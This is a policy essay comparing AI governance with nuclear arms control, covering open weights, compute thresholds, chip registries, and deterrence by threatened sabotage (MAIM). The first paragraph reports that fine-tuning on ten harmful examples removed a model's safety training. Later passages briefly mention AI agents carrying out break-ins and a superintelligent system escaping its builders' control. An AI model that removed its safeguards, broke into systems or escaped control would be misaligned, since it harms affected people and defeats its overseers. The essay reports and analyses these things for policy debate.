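R1 also had *open weights*, meaning that anyone could download and run it. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software lets people run compressed versions of some of them on home computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. Users can also remove a model's safety training. In one experiment, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safeguards. The model's weights were private, but its owner let customers adjust it, so keeping the weights private did not prevent this.

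Gomes argues from this that restrictions may push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored software. They would also hurt poorer countries, since only 30 countries have public cloud centres with AI chips and the rest depend heavily on models that others have trained. Gomes would let model weights be distributed widely and build the safeguards into chips, overseen by an international body like the IAEA. That would do little about the chips people already own, which have no such safeguards.

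Models of a given ability keep getting cheaper. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training costs have not necessarily fallen as fast, but better methods reduce them too. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a run that took 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 in five years, and a fixed legal threshold would no longer cover it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges this problem and suggests that experts regularly lower the threshold, based on tests of what smaller training runs can achieve. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules, until inspectors could no longer keep up.

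Controlling chips is still a good way to govern the most advanced training runs, which need huge data centres and parts from a handful of companies, but it is a poor way to control abilities that AI reached a few years ago. Sastry and colleagues say that compute rules may do more to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it, and they want societies to use the extra time to build defences.

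Delay in controlling chips does more harm than delay in controlling uranium did. Uranium controls also weakened as prospectors found more ore and centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller, but that took decades, and a country that wanted a bomb in 1970 still had to produce the fissile material. If a chip rule came even five years after a dangerous model, many people might already be able to train their own, and if someone had published the model's weights, the rule would come too late to keep it from spreading.

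Chip rules introduced late have one advantage over late nuclear rules, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while plutonium from the 1940s would still work in a bomb. A registry that began with new chips would soon include most of the chips a frontier developer would want, even if nobody ever found the old ones. The registry would help only while the most advanced models still needed large data centres.

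## How AI differs from the bomb in its builders, its uses and its dangers

Even if governments could track every advanced chip, regulating AI would differ from regulating the bomb. Private companies build AI and sell it to the public, and most of its uses are harmless. No AI disaster has shocked the world as Hiroshima did, and better AI may never stop being useful to armed forces. Critics of the nuclear comparison raise all of these differences, but some weaken the case for late rules more than others.

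### Companies that decide for everyone

American officials often describe AI development as a new Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists a year later, several objected that the phrase hides the fact that the US government is not the main builder of AI and so cannot manage the risks through central secrecy or direct control (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026). *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

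Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. A launch could kill people within half an hour, while the harm from releasing a model could come later, if users turned it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to such a release. Some members of Congress want more than one person to approve any first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve several people in the decision. Requiring a licence to release a model, as in the MONITOR Act, would likewise prevent a company head from deciding alone.

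Private ownership makes AI harder to regulate the longer Congress waits. In 1946 Congress could put atomic energy under a government monopoly because hardly any private owners stood to lose from it. AI companies already have customers, investors and lobbyists, and they will have more to lose later. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman argues in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that private ownership also complicates treaties. Cold War negotiators knew their own country's arsenal in detail, but a government might not know what one of its companies has built. A company might also act alone in a crisis, for instance by hacking a foreign rival.

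But a government has far more power over a company than over another state. Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln nationalised the telegraph network during the Civil War, and that Washington could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies support the military. He also describes a gentler bargain. Companies would give the government earlier access to their models, and the government would share intelligence about foreign adversaries and offer federal sites that have their own power supply. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which holds each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

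Private ownership of AI probably makes rules that come after the technology harder to adopt but easier to enforce. No company has a veto in the UN Security Council, although its home government may have one and use it to protect the company.

### The cost of restricting a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the defence-policy scholars Horowitz and Kahn, objects to the comparison because AI is useful for almost everything. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, so even clumsy nuclear rules did not affect most of the economy. AI is closer to electricity in its range of uses. Klyman and Piliero add that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and that no setting separates the two uses. They think the line between peaceful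 and military uses is much clearer for nuclear technology, which is only partly true, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material.

Late rules for AI face a serious difficulty because many people may already depend on the models being regulated. When the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, very few civilians had to change anything. If a government withdrew a popular AI model, it would interrupt the work of people who had done nothing wrong. People may also come to depend on a model quickly. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022.

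Horowitz and Kahn would rely mainly on institutions that already govern particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies can often act without a new statute or treaty, which would shorten the lag. But some dangers fall outside any one sector. A drug regulator, for example, has no reason to examine a model that breaks into computer networks while its developer is still testing it. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn also doubted that AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. Similar doubts about hacking have been hard to sustain since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

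Rules can treat some kinds of AI differently from others, however. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that nuclear-style international control could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. AI with minimal risks could have light rules like those for the internet. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, he uses the governance of genetic engineering as a model. The cost objection is therefore strong against restricting AI in general but much weaker against restricting a few very large training runs.

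Governments can also limit what people do with a technology instead of who has it. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how closely their warships could approach each other, but not which warships they could build. Klyman and Piliero think this made the agreement more durable as naval technology changed. The agreement also requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest similar notices for large training runs and dangerous AI incidents. Rules like these can work even after everyone has the technology, as long as someone still controls it.

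### No Hiroshima

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could instead spread through the economy as electricity and aviation did. Even after American aircraft caught radioactive particles from the Soviet test of 1949 on paper filters, Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb. Rehman doesn't expect there to be any way of detecting superintelligence that is as good as those filters.

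Experts also disagree about the dangers of AI much more than they did about the effects of a nuclear explosion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, warn that it could threaten human existence, and Elon Musk has called it a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn reply that AI is "not a weapon at all". They argue that the nuclear rules depended on a global consensus that came from the bomb's use in war, and that AI has nothing comparable.

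If that is right, AI rules might come much later than the nuclear ones did, or not at all. But the shared shock of Hiroshima did less for nuclear governance than this argument implies. Almost everyone agreed afterward that the bomb was terrible, and the talks of 1946 to 1949 still failed. Agreement about a danger helps to start negotiations, but the parties can still want incompatible things.

Waiting for an AI Hiroshima could be a mistake, because harm from AI may build up slowly without any single event that makes everyone agree to act. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow a nuclear war, than like the war itself. It warns that comparing AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

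### Why a second-best bomb was good enough

Once a superpower could be sure of destroying the other after absorbing a first strike, it gained little from more nuclear warheads. By 1972 the superpowers could accept some limits because neither gave up anything it needed to retaliate. Klyman and Piliero list "advantages that don't plateau" among the features that only AI has. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs.

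If a slightly better AI is only slightly more useful, a country can accept being a little behind, or give up a small lead in a negotiation, without losing much. Superintelligence is the hard case because, as Horowitz and Kahn concede, it might give its first owner a lasting advantage. A government that expects such an advantage has the same reason to refuse limits that the United States had in 1946.

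AI might even undermine the nuclear stalemate by exposing missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. An OpenAI paper on international security considers what would happen if AI packed a century of military science into every decade. Before the last of 12 planned American missile submarines first went to sea, science would be 50 years beyond what was expected by the time it retired. Rehman thinks AI would also help submarines hide. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the heat and radar signals of real equipment, and underwater drones could similarly imitate submarines. He expects AI to distort nuclear deterrence but not abolish it.

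Delay had one benefit in the Cold War. It gave the superpowers time to reach a rough equality that made bargaining easier. AI rivals might wait and never reach such a plateau, and of the differences discussed so far, this one most weakens the case for late rules. Even near-equality could be dangerous. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, there are particular risks when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

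### Sabotage as a substitute for the plateau

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals could reach a stalemate over AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They called this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and no promise to use it peacefully would reassure them. Its rivals would therefore threaten to wreck the project before it succeeded. Each country would expect this and hold back from the riskiest step, which is to let AI systems do AI research without people.

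*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of threats that would start with cyberattacks and tampering with models and end with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It says a standoff based on these threats may happen by default, and draws a parallel with the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) similarly want countries to avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

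Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that threats to sabotage AI lack some advantages of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI advances by small steps, and it is hard to say which one justifies an attack. Destroyed data centres can be rebuilt elsewhere. A Chinese threat to sabotage American AI may not be believable either, since the United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

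Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges sabotage by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a country that strikes before its rival finishes its AI project does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But that example also supports their critics, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it might protect an American data centre from Chinese sabotage too.

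It is also hard to see what a rival is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling chips and mistaking a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a better training method that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's progress surprised American officials. The first mistake could start a conflict, and the second would mean the threat was not carried out when it was needed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise identifies as a key assumption that outsiders can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to respond once AI is doing the research.

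Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the incentives. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and so does a country that ignores the threat and suffers an attack, so it might as well continue. Suppose success is worth V, an attack costs C on top of the lost programme, and the chance of being stopped is p. Continuing is better than giving up when

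(1 − p) × V > p × C

If a country would lose nothing by being stopped, racing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. If it would lose a tenth of what it stands to gain, a threat to stop it works only when the chance of being stopped is above about 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is, in effect, to increase the loss. A country that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures, which would also make war more likely.

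Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is apt but discouraging, because the attacks on Iran damaged its enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to find its enriched uranium. Sabotage could give governments time to reach an AI agreement while destroying the openness the agreement would need. MAIM's defenders see it as a stopgap for the years before governments can verify each other's restraint, so it could not replace binding rules.

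*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough or attack would be less decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. This approach is closer to how the nuclear stalemate formed, since the superpowers became more secure once they had missiles that could survive an attack. Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), finds traditional arms control poorly suited to AI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

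### Differences that could help

A bomb in storage mostly threatens other countries, while a superintelligent system might escape the control of the government or company that built it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to be alarmed if it let AI design its own successors. A leading country that shared that fear would have a reason to accept limits while still ahead, which Truman's government never really had. But it would have to believe in the danger, and experts still disagree about it.

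Rivals may also want each other's AI to be safe. Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. They quote a former White House official, Jason Matheny, who wants an equivalent for AI. Research by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, suggests that sharing safety technology is easier when the devices are simple. With complex technology, the country offering help has to reveal sensitive information, so the two sides need to trust each other more.

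Wider public use could also help lawmakers. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was, whereas any legislator can try a chatbot. Accidents are also easier to notice when companies have millions of customers and their systems act on other people's computers. Americans waited more than fifty years to learn how close one of the Goldsboro bombs had come to exploding, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents became public within months. Such warnings could prompt a rule before a catastrophe. The main gap in what outsiders can see is inside the companies, which run their most capable systems before the public sees them.

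### Whether the comparison is useful at all

Horowitz and Kahn think designing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting were less dismissive. They doubted that anyone could copy the whole nuclear system for AI, but they thought small agreements, shared testing methods and voluntary limits could grow into something larger.

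Hatz gives the most systematic defence of the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She included only works that examine nuclear history, theory or institutions and draw recommendations for AI from them. These 43 works fall into four groups.

| Subject | What researchers study | Typical lesson for AI |
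|---|---|---|
| Early development | Fission research and the first attempts at control | A shock can briefly make radical proposals acceptable |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races and export controls | Rivals need a shared idea of what a stable balance looks like |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Combine features of several bodies instead of copying one |
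| Domestic safety | Reactor regulation and liability | Decide in advance which risks are acceptable and which incidents companies must report |

Her main finding is that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require AI to resemble the bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, as supporters of MAIM do, which helps them say exactly where AI differs. They look for mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan, which Moscow could see as a way to preserve American dominance. They also use the radical plans of 1946 to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

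This is a good answer to people who reject the comparison just because the technologies differ. It is weaker evidence of how often the comparison misleads, because Hatz's selection rules favoured writers who had found something in nuclear history to recommend. She also notes that AI is changing so fast that a different nuclear episode may become the most relevant one before researchers finish studying the last.

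The claim that late AI rules could work because late nuclear rules did also requires more of the analogy than the uses Hatz defends. It is a prediction, so AI has to resemble nuclear weapons in whatever made the nuclear rules effective. Here the lack of a plateau in AI's military value matters more than private ownership, because governments have long experience of regulating companies and very little of persuading a rival to give up a growing advantage.
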